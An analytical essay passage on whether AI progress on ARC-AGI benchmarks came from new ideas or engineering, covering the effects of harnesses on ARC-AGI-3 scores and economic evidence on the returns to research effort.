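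These systems are good evidence that ideas can replace computing power, at least on one narrow kind of problem, but they can't do other tasks such as reading an invoice. Their cost advantage can also shrink without any new idea, because a competitor can cut its prices. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model that scored 29.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at about one fifty-seventh of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2 per cent. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, which left the model at about one eleventh of Luna's cost.

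### Scoring ARC Prize's prediction

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) judged that for the format of ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the accuracy gap was "now primarily bottlenecked by engineering", while closing the efficiency gap still depended on science and ideas. It gave no date or number, so deciding whether the judgment was right takes some interpretation. It probably meant that companies could buy high scores by spending more on known methods, but nobody knew how to reach those scores within the contest's limits.

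The first half of the statement has held up well. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, six months after the statement, and models from several companies had passed 90 per cent by the autumn. So many rivals reaching that level so quickly looks more like the result of engineering than of a new idea, though some company may have had an important idea and kept it secret.

The efficiency gap closed in a year. Four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in the 2026 contest, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent. Entries ran on four Nvidia L4 chips for at most twelve hours to solve 240 puzzles, or 12 minutes of chip time per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, so the winners spent no more than about 42 cents a puzzle. A year earlier,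 Poetiq had spent more than seventy times as much per puzzle and scored much lower.

It is harder to say whether this took a new idea. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, and entrants were using versions of both before ARC Prize made its statement. Nguyen and Trinh, who also entered, describe in detail how far engineering could go on the same computer. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it scored 26.81 per cent. They limited how long it could reason, had it write a program after each answer to check against the examples, and made sure every puzzle got one long attempt before any got a second. These changes in procedure and some extra training raised the score to 44.03 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the procedure. A larger open model was too big to run efficiently in the chips' memory, so they removed the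 parts of the network that mattered least for such puzzles. With a tool for checking programs, it scored 56.67 per cent.

That is still more than thirty points below Chen, and good scheduling may not account for the rest. But every team could also start from a better model than before. Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.4 per cent at $0.45 a puzzle when it has no time limit. When ARC Prize made its statement, the best commercial model it had verified without an outside loop, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20. The number of teams also rose, from 1,455 in the single contest of 2025 to 8,466 across the two contests of 2026. Four teams passed the mark in the same year, which suggests that better models and more entrants explain much of the improvement, though entrants also borrow each other's methods.

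ARC Prize was therefore right about accuracy and probably too pessimistic about efficiency. If the winners needed a new idea, it took less than a year to find, so describing the gap as a lack of ideas was a poor way to predict how long it would last.

ARC Prize could fairly reply that it meant efficiency in Chollet's sense, the amount of experience a system needs. The open models in Nguyen and Trinh's entry were trained on far more text than any person could read. Systems that learn only from the puzzles give a better measure of the gap in efficiency between AI and people, and their scores improved as well. Faisal mentions a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, far above TRM's 8 per cent but well short of what people can do.

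### Search, a new paradigm or familiar puzzles

Search clearly helped raise scores, but the measured gains were modest. Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score by spending 38 times as much, whereas the best verified score for a commercial model alone rose by about 58 points in the year after ARC Prize's statement, from 37.6 to 95.8 per cent. Newer models may also use more computing on each answer, and without published costs nobody outside the companies can separate that effect from improvements in the models themselves.

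Search also needs a way to check candidate answers. Chollet and his colleagues wrote that AI systems could reliably automate a task without new science if the model already had enough knowledge of the subject and the task gave feedback that a program could verify. ARC's example pairs provide that feedback, and the matching order would provide it for some of the wine merchant's invoices. Nothing comparable exists for decisions that rely on the clerk's feel for how the firm does business, so the merchant could sample a thousand answers and still have no way to choose among them.

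ARC Prize attributed the 2024 jump to reasoning systems, which it ranked in importance with the invention of language models. This is the better explanation. In ARC Prize's tests, models that wrote a single chain of thought had tended to stop at around 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and the released o3 got well past that without the preview's enormous budget. The kind of training used for reasoning systems also brought large gains in mathematics and programming. The explanation fits what happened in competition mathematics, where larger models barely helped until a fairly cheap change of method made further spending worthwhile.

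The third possibility is that the models had become familiar with the puzzles. While ARC Prize was testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. ARC Prize thinks this familiarity helps, but could not tell how much, or whether any company had created it on purpose.

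Leaked answers can't explain the 2026 contest results, because the private puzzles never reached a company's servers and the entries ran offline, but familiarity with the style of puzzle might explain some of them. Nguyen and Trinh built new grid puzzles with their own generator and tried 30 of them on versions of Qwen3.8-27B that they had trained for ARC. With the longer thinking limit, the models solved 3 to 5 of the 30 (10 to 17 per cent), compared with 30 to 33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 test grids. The new puzzles were larger and no person had tried them, so they may have been harder.

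Training on other grid puzzles did little for the smaller NVARC model either. Further training on real ARC puzzles raised its average score from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent, but adding nearly 96,000 generated puzzles brought no further gain. What the model learned from the real puzzles seems fairly specific to them.

Changing a test's format is a better way to check whether a model's score depends on familiarity with that format. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

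## How much of the ARC-AGI-3 gap was the software around the model

The fall from 92.5 to 7.8 per cent is weaker evidence of a missing idea than it seems. By early September, a newer model had scored 99.9 per cent on the same games, partly because of better software around the model.

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and allows up to seven actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player carries a symbol that must match a target, turns it by touching a moving marker, and refuels at stations that work only once. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

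The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the AI takes. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The value of *h* is roughly the median among people who finished. Later levels count for more. A score of 40 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the AI finished 40 per cent of the games.

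ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), public scores do not measure progress towards AGI. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

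Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, Chollet and colleagues wrote that its new format would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. Mike Knoop had written in ARC Prize (2025) that AGI still needed new ideas. The first results fitted these expectations, since the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by the two newer models. Both had scored below 0.5 per cent, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed to faults in their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, reached 7.8 per cent in July, a figure The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous".

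### Keeping the reasoning between moves

Three weeks later OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the official harness. A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it acts, and the harness discarded this after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief comments it had sent with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is about forty grids, and a single hard level can take more than forty moves.

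OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored about 48 per cent.

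The widely repeated jump from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent is misleading because the lower figure comes from the harder semi-private games. In a like-for-like comparison, changing the software around the model still nearly tripled the same model's score, and it saved money. Paying for more thinking per move would have been the wrong way to try to close the gap.

### Writing each game's rules as a program

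Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema. The model writes a program that takes the current grid and an action and predicts the next grid. Schema runs the program over every move made so far and lists the wrong predictions, which immediately reveals when a revision fixes one rule but breaks another. The model can then search inside the program for a winning sequence without using moves in the real game. Schema plays the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the result differs from the prediction. In one example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue, which meant that the program lacked a rule about colour.

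In July the team reported 98.98 per cent on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Second attempts raised that figure somewhat, because the team reran any game scoring below 80 with another model and kept the higher score. Their September paper, *Schema* (2026), gives 99.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5 alone, which used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline.

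The paper also makes a more informative comparison, testing four model configurations on the public games with different software around them. They scored 1.2 to 20.2 per cent in the official harness and 45.4 to 62.3 per cent in Claude Code and Codex, the ordinary programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. With Schema, they scored 86.1 to 99.2 per cent. Roughly half the improvement therefore came from letting a model keep notes and run code, which Claude Code and Codex do for every user.

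Other teams had similar success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100 per cent on the public games for $2,986. Tycho can also write a program that models a game's rules and test it. In August Nvidia reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on the public games with Nvidia's own harness. *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone* (Linford, 2026) compares that with 30 per cent without the harness, but the lower score is the official result on the semi-private games, so the comparison overstates the harness's effect.

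### How much the newer models added

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent for $26,098 (about $474 a game) in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 (about $342 a game) in the adapter.

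By December several companies' models showed the same pattern, according to figures from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in November.

| Model | Games | Standard harness (%) | Reasoning kept and context compacted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Semi-private | 7.8 | none reported |
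| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Semi-private | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | Semi-private | 81.2 | none reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | Semi-private | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8, which mixes a change of model with a change in the software around it (the harness). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did this. The two effects can be roughly separated. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, the score rose about 91 points, from 7.8 to 98.6 per cent. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 55 of those points and the software for 36. Calculating the split with the software changed first requires GPT-5.6's semi-private score with its reasoning kept, which nobody has published.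 If the software added 25 points on the semi-private games, as it did on the public ones, the model accounts for the other 66.

So the newer model supplied about 60 to 72 per cent of the rise, and the software supplied the rest. The split is rough, partly because scores are capped at 100, which limits what the adapter could add to a model as strong as Astra. The two effects also depend on each other, because OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and a harness that deletes it puts them in conditions they were not trained for.

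In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because better reasoning saved moves. In the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The extra reasoning in the standard harness had only partly made up for poor memory.

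### Which harnesses are fair

ARC Prize used such bare software because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had prepared it for the games. In an early trial, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one further game, but on another the score was 0 with or without it.

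The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its results, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results side by side.

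This rule is sensible, but some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI's two settings clearly pass. Claude Code and Codex seem to pass too, although the original official test allowed no tools. Schema is harder to judge because its makers could study the public games while they worked on it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Floridi, 2026) proposes recording exactly which model ran in which harness, since changing the harness can change the same model's score several-fold. Readers could use that record to judge for themselves what is fair.

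Under Chollet's rule, a general memory setting closed a good part of a gap that many people had blamed on the models' reasoning. Closing that part took no new idea and little engineering, because the setting was already on sale. Those people had mistakenly judged the model by its behaviour in a single harness. They would have had reason to doubt that judgement if they had applied the first of the four tests, whether any known method reduces the failure. ARC Prize's own trial had shown before the launch that the right software could take a model from 0 to 97 per cent on at least one game.

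Memory explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below the average human tester even when its reasoning was kept. A new model, Astra, closed the rest five weeks later. OpenAI has not explained how it trained Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that took a new idea or more of the same training.

### Whether people supplied the missing idea

Someone who thinks an idea was missing can reply that the harness designers supplied it. Schema is the best case for this. It makes the model write down a theory, test it against every past observation and stop when a prediction fails. That is a fair summary of scientific method, and the models did not follow it reliably until Zeng's team made them. In the team's tests on the ten hardest public games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with all of Schema, 58.8 with the rules in prose and 52.4 without the check after each move.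 In one game, the model without this check assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong, and ran out of energy.

The reply is much weaker against the provider adapter, which contains no advice about games or theories. With the adapter, Astra devised its own compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan and to track the state of play. Schema makes other models do something similar. ARC Prize had expected models to absorb the best general ideas from outside harnesses, as had happened with written-out reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became part of o1. Astra may be another example, but it came out only weeks after Schema, so OpenAI may well have developed the approach independently.

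Hand-crafted tools can also lower a model's score. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent, used a light, general harness around a small open model in an earlier round, and hand-crafted tools lowered its score, according to ARC Prize. There is some evidence that Schema's method is general too. At medium effort, it raised the number of games Astra won from 11 to 19 out of 21 in DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. DiG-bench appeared in August, after Schema's first results, so the original design can't have been copied from it.

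Gary Marcus, who argued in 2020 that AI needed explicit symbols, sees Astra's notation as the idea he had been asking for. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" but warns that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He has a point, since a list of exact rules is the kind of symbolic model he described. But he had expected that AI would need a redesign to use such symbols, and a language model wrote these itself.

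For a forecast, how long the idea took and how much it cost matter more than who had it. If people did supply it, several small groups did so within about four months of the launch, for a few thousand dollars a run, which is a very short wait for a missing idea. It would be more worrying if people had to supply a new idea for every new kind of task. The early trial gives some reason to fear this, because one harness worked very well on one game and not at all on another.

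Daniel would point out that ARC Prize's harnesses keep what a model has learned only until the end of a game, so the next game starts from nothing, as the wine merchant's next session does. The games also give immediate, exact feedback on every move, which the merchant's business doesn't. OpenAI presented Astra's score as a sign that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, and Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking.

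### ARC-AGI-4 and what a low first score can show

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will aim at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The first scores may well be close to zero, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't.

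A score near zero would show that the models of early 2027 could not do those tasks in the harness ARC Prize used, but it would be very little help in predicting how soon AI systems would be able to. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 all started at or near zero, yet the best systems took about five years to pass 85 per cent on the first, about a year on the second and less than six months on the third. The ARC-AGI-3 systems did so with the provider adapter, and no model had passed 85 per cent in the standard harness by December.

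The next few results should be more useful than the first. If a crude harness built for a handful of the new tasks raises the score on some of them, at least one known method works and there is something to spend money on. If scores stay near zero through two or three generations of models, in several general harnesses and at rising cost, a missing idea becomes much more likely. Even then the wait might not be long, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose suddenly after four nearly flat years.

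## Whether more researchers produce proportionally more ideas

The ARC Prize contests can't show how much extra researchers help, because the larger field of 2026 also had better models to start from. Economists have studied this effect over much longer periods, in whole industries and countries, using an equation called the idea production function.

### The equation and its two exponents

Most later work uses a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

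*g* = *θ* × *R*^λ × *A*^−β.

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is the number of researchers and *θ* is a constant. Nobody can count knowledge directly, so *A* is usually a measure of what knowledge makes possible, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

The exponent λ reflects how much effort researchers lose by duplicating each other's work. Suppose a field has a hundred experiments worth trying, and nobody knows what anyone else is doing. Ten researchers who each pick one at random will cover between nine and ten different experiments. A hundred researchers will cover only about 63. Ten times the staff gives 6.6 times the coverage, so λ is about 0.8. Going from a hundred researchers to a thousand covers the remaining 37 experiments, and λ over that range is only 0.2. Real researchers raise λ by talking to each other and lower it by crowding into fashionable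 topics.

λ is the resource elasticity described earlier, applied to research staff. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce new ideas about 3.2 times as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed staff can keep knowledge growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 3, each doubling of knowledge cuts the growth rate for that staff to an eighth. Restoring the old rate takes 8 times as many researchers if λ is 1, and 64 times as many if λ is 0.5.

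Over long periods of steady growth, knowledge grows at λ/β times the rate at which research staff grows. Economists call this ratio *r*, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.5 and β is 3, *r* is one-sixth, so a staff growing by 6 per cent a year would keep knowledge growing by 1 per cent a year.

The ratio is less useful for working out when a field will reach a particular milestone. With a fixed staff, the time needed to raise knowledge from *A*₀ to *A*₁ is

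*T* = (*A*₁^β − *A*₀^β) ÷ (*βθR*^λ).

β affects the length of the wait, but hiring changes only *R*^λ. If λ is 0.5, having ten times as many researchers cuts a twenty-year wait to a little over six years, whatever the value of β. Forecasting how much extra researchers would shorten the wait therefore requires λ, but most studies estimate *r*.

### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some useful result divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not look like more people.

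For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom's team found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also measured research productivity for the whole American economy, using the growth of total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital). By that measure, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years.

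Research productivity fell at a similar rate in both cases, but β is about 0.2 for Moore's law and 3.1 for the whole economy, assuming that λ is 1. Chip density grew so fast that the extra researchers were spread over more than twenty doublings, and each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more people than the one before. Doubling the whole economy's productivity would take between eight and nine times as many people. AI software has improved at a pace much closer to that of chips, so the economy-wide β is probably too high for it.

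Research productivity has fallen steeply for new drugs too. According to the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed very little trend. The appendix notes that counting drugs ignores how important each one is. It also cites work by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. If duplication is the problem, drugs need not have become harder to discover, and paying companies to publish their failures could partly fix it.

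### What the critics say about the measurements

Dividing research spending by wages gives a reliable count of researchers only if their average ability stays the same. Far more people went to university in 2015 than in 1949, so the average graduate may be less able, and a large rise in spending may draw in people who are less productive than those already in the field. To allow for this, Bloom's team tried adding a percentage point a year to wage growth. Their conclusion still held, although the decline in research productivity across the economy slowed to 4.1 per cent a year and β fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

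Deciding whose work counts is harder. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but gave up, because the improvements came from research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't construct a series covering all that research. The writer Alexey Guzey and his co-authors argue that even the results for Moore's law change a good deal under other reasonable ways of counting researchers.

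Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) raise a more serious difficulty in *Estimating Idea Production*. They tried to estimate λ and β separately from the American data for 1948 to 2014, when research staff grew by 5.15 per cent a year and productivity by 1.41 per cent. The two series rose together so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating the exponents as three independent observations would be.

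The data fit a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 almost as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55. In the first case, ten times the researchers would give ten times the flow of ideas, and in the second about three times. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. Hardly anyone believes that, and the result doesn't show it to be true. But these data can't determine λ, so any specific value has to rest on other evidence or assumptions.

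The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that a widening gap between research effort and results doesn't by itself show that ideas are inherently harder to find. Scientists may instead be working under worse conditions, such as spending more of their week on grant applications. This matters for AI because a new laboratory can avoid bad institutions, but it would still face any shortage of easy ideas.

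All these criticisms leave *r* for the whole economy well below 1, provided that researchers matter at all. When Erdil and colleagues assumed that λ was positive, they estimated *r* at 0.25, close to the estimate from Bloom's team.

### Large fields and new ideas

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to measure the effect of crowding more directly by studying citations among about 90 million papers. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to already famous papers, and the list of leading papers changes more slowly. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

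Chu and Evans think that when a literature is very large, readers can't give every paper enough attention, so they cite work that everyone already knows and overlook promising new papers before these can gather support. If so, adding researchers could slow the spread of new ideas as well as lead to duplicated work.

In their supplement, they acknowledge a rival explanation, that fields grow and settle down at the same time. Researchers in a young field try many approaches and find one that works, and more people then join because it works. In that case, the stable list of leading papers would be a result of success, and hiring fewer people would not bring back the early variety. The transformer fits this account fairly well. AI researchers have cited "Attention Is All You Need" for nearly a decade because they still use the design.

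Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index of how far each replaced the work before it. A paper's index is the average score of all later papers that cite it or any of its references. A later paper scores +1 if it cites only the original paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and any of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. If six later papers cite only the original paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

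The average score fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field of science between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed roughly constant, while the total number of papers grew enormously. Taken at face value, these figures mean that many more scientists produced about the same number of big new ideas each year.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the reported decline. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because nobody can cite references it doesn't have. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that databases had failed to record the references of many such papers, and that the resulting false scores of 1 explain the decline. Park's team replied that the decline remains after they allow for such papers. Another objection is that reference lists have grown longer, which pushes the index towards zero even if papers are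 as original as before.

Park and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use citations. They reasoned that new discoveries bring new words, so they measured the variety and novelty of the words in papers and patents, and both declined too. Word choice is a loose measure of originality, but missing references don't affect it. Average originality has probably fallen, but by much less than 90 per cent. Important ideas could still be appearing at a steady rate among a much larger number of ordinary papers.

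### Returns to research in software and machine learning

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for several kinds of software, which are closer to AI than the whole economy is. These include SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. For most kinds of software, they measured output as how fast the computing needed for a given result falls. For reinforcement learning, they used how fast the amount of practice a system needs falls.

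| Area | Measure of research effort | Estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Chess program (Stockfish) | Tests run per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
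| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Returns in software look clearly better than in the economy as a whole. But the estimates in the bottom four rows are rough, because each combines broad starting assumptions with a single figure for the rate of progress over a period of years. They leave λ very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90 per cent range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so ten times the researchers might double the speed of progress or multiply it by a million.

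Stockfish has the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength and daily records of effort. Its estimated λ is 0.39, so ten times the effort makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. But effort here is the number of trials that volunteers' computers ran to check whether a proposed change made the program play better. The estimate therefore measures the return to testing more ideas, which may differ from the return to having more people think of them. The volunteers may also have run more tests when someone had a promising idea, in which case progress partly caused the effort.

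The Stockfish data also suggest that the quick way of estimating *r*, dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, can overestimate it. For Stockfish, this gives 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate. People often use the quick method for AI because there isn't enough data for anything better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, compares a rise in AI efficiency of about 2.5 times a year with a rise in OpenAI's staff of about 2.3 times a year, which gives an *r* a little over 1. If the method were as far off as it was for Stockfish, the true value would be below 0.4. The difference matters mainly if AI systems can do the research themselves, because progress could then keep accelerating if *r* is above 1.

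The estimates for AI may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they all come from years when computing power grew very fast, so better chips and bigger budgets may have produced some of the gains that the calculation attributes to researchers. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is a clear example. AI researchers are also as hard to count as the inventors of better light bulbs, because a narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work AI researchers use, while a broad count includes many people who had nothing to do with the progress.

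For AI research staff, a λ of about 0.3 to 0.8 seems a reasonable working range. It is based on the Stockfish figure, what we know about duplication, and a survey of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Current data are not enough to rule out 0.2 or 1.

### More papers in 2026

AI tools have recently made papers much easier to write, which makes the number of papers an even worse measure of ideas. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before journals review them, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions then nearly doubled again in only two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

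In October the server limited every author to two submissions a month while it improves its moderation. Its volunteer moderators used to rely on a natural limit to how fast anyone could write, but Boboris writes that this limit is now "up for debate".

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have. She argues that researchers who use AI agents can now get from a question to a result in days, and that people are still choosing the questions. She may well be right that the cap holds back some good work. Submissions in the server's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and at least some of the extra papers are probably useful. But it is very unlikely that AI researchers are having six times as many good ideas. Nobody has measured how many they are having, and we can't infer it from the doubling of submissions.

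AI tools also save researchers time, which is simpler to put into the equation. If a scientist who works 45 hours a week saves seven of them and spends them all on more research, they get 52 hours' worth of work done. With λ at 0.5, that would speed up progress by about 7 per cent.

If scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, helping them think of more won't speed up their work unless they can also test faster. That would weaken the case for hiring more people to come up with ideas, at least in fields where testing takes lab space and several months. In AI research, a test mostly takes computing power. Even a long backlog may not include the idea that Daniel thinks is missing.

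### Ideas as draws from a distribution

An estimate of λ or *r* averages over many ideas, most of them small, so it may be a poor guide to a rare large one. A 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum shows why. Kortum wanted to explain why the number of patents had barely grown while the number of researchers had risen so much. In his model, the quality of each new idea is drawn at random, and an idea improves the technology only if it is better than the best one so far.

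As the record gets higher, fewer draws beat it. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 draws will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each hundredfold increase in effort improves the best idea by less than the one before.

The chance of setting a new record in a given year is that year's share of all the draws ever made. If a field has had the same number of researchers for ten years, its chance of beating its best idea in the eleventh is 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. If it has ten times as many researchers that year, the chance rises to 50 per cent. If it then keeps the larger staff, the chance falls to 33 per cent the next year and 25 per cent the year after, and is back to 9 per cent within ten years of the expansion. A burst of hiring therefore makes a breakthrough more likely only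 for a while, and the staff must keep growing to hold the chance steady. This result holds for any smooth distribution, but how much a new record improves on the old one depends on the distribution's shape. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, extra draws improve the best idea much more than they would under a bell curve.

A missing idea is slightly different because it only has to be good enough to solve the problem. While the chance of finding it is small, that chance rises almost in proportion to the number of draws, but it may be tiny to begin with. Suppose an idea has to be six standard deviations above the mean to solve Daniel's problem, and the field makes a million draws a year. The chance of success is about 0.1 per cent a year, and ten times as many draws raise it to about 1 per cent. If the researchers instead find a new approach that raises the mean by one standard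 deviation, a million draws have a 25 per cent chance, so the new approach helps far more than the extra staff.

Stockfish went through a change of this sort in 2020. For years its contributors had improved it by testing small changes to a hand-written scoring formula. Then they adopted a small neural network for judging positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had developed the network for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the count of Stockfish tests doesn't include the work that led to it. In simulations, Erdil and colleagues' fitted model rarely produced a jump that large, even though it was a kind of model that allows for jumps. Anyone estimating returns from the years before 2020 would have expected steady small gains, and more testing of the old formula would probably have produced them.

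In a forecast, the equation should therefore include only the researchers working on approaches that might produce the missing idea. If a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, but the number trying something other than refinements of the current paradigm rises only from 10 to 20, then twice as many people are searching for a missing idea. With λ at 0.5, the search is about 1.4 times as fast.

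## Whether computing power and AI researchers can supply missing ideas

AI models may soon be able to do an AI researcher's job. A laboratory could then run ten thousand copies on its own chips and assign a thousand of them to look outside the current paradigm, without hiring anyone. In that case, money could buy a search for the missing idea, and Daniel's worry would matter much less to a forecast.

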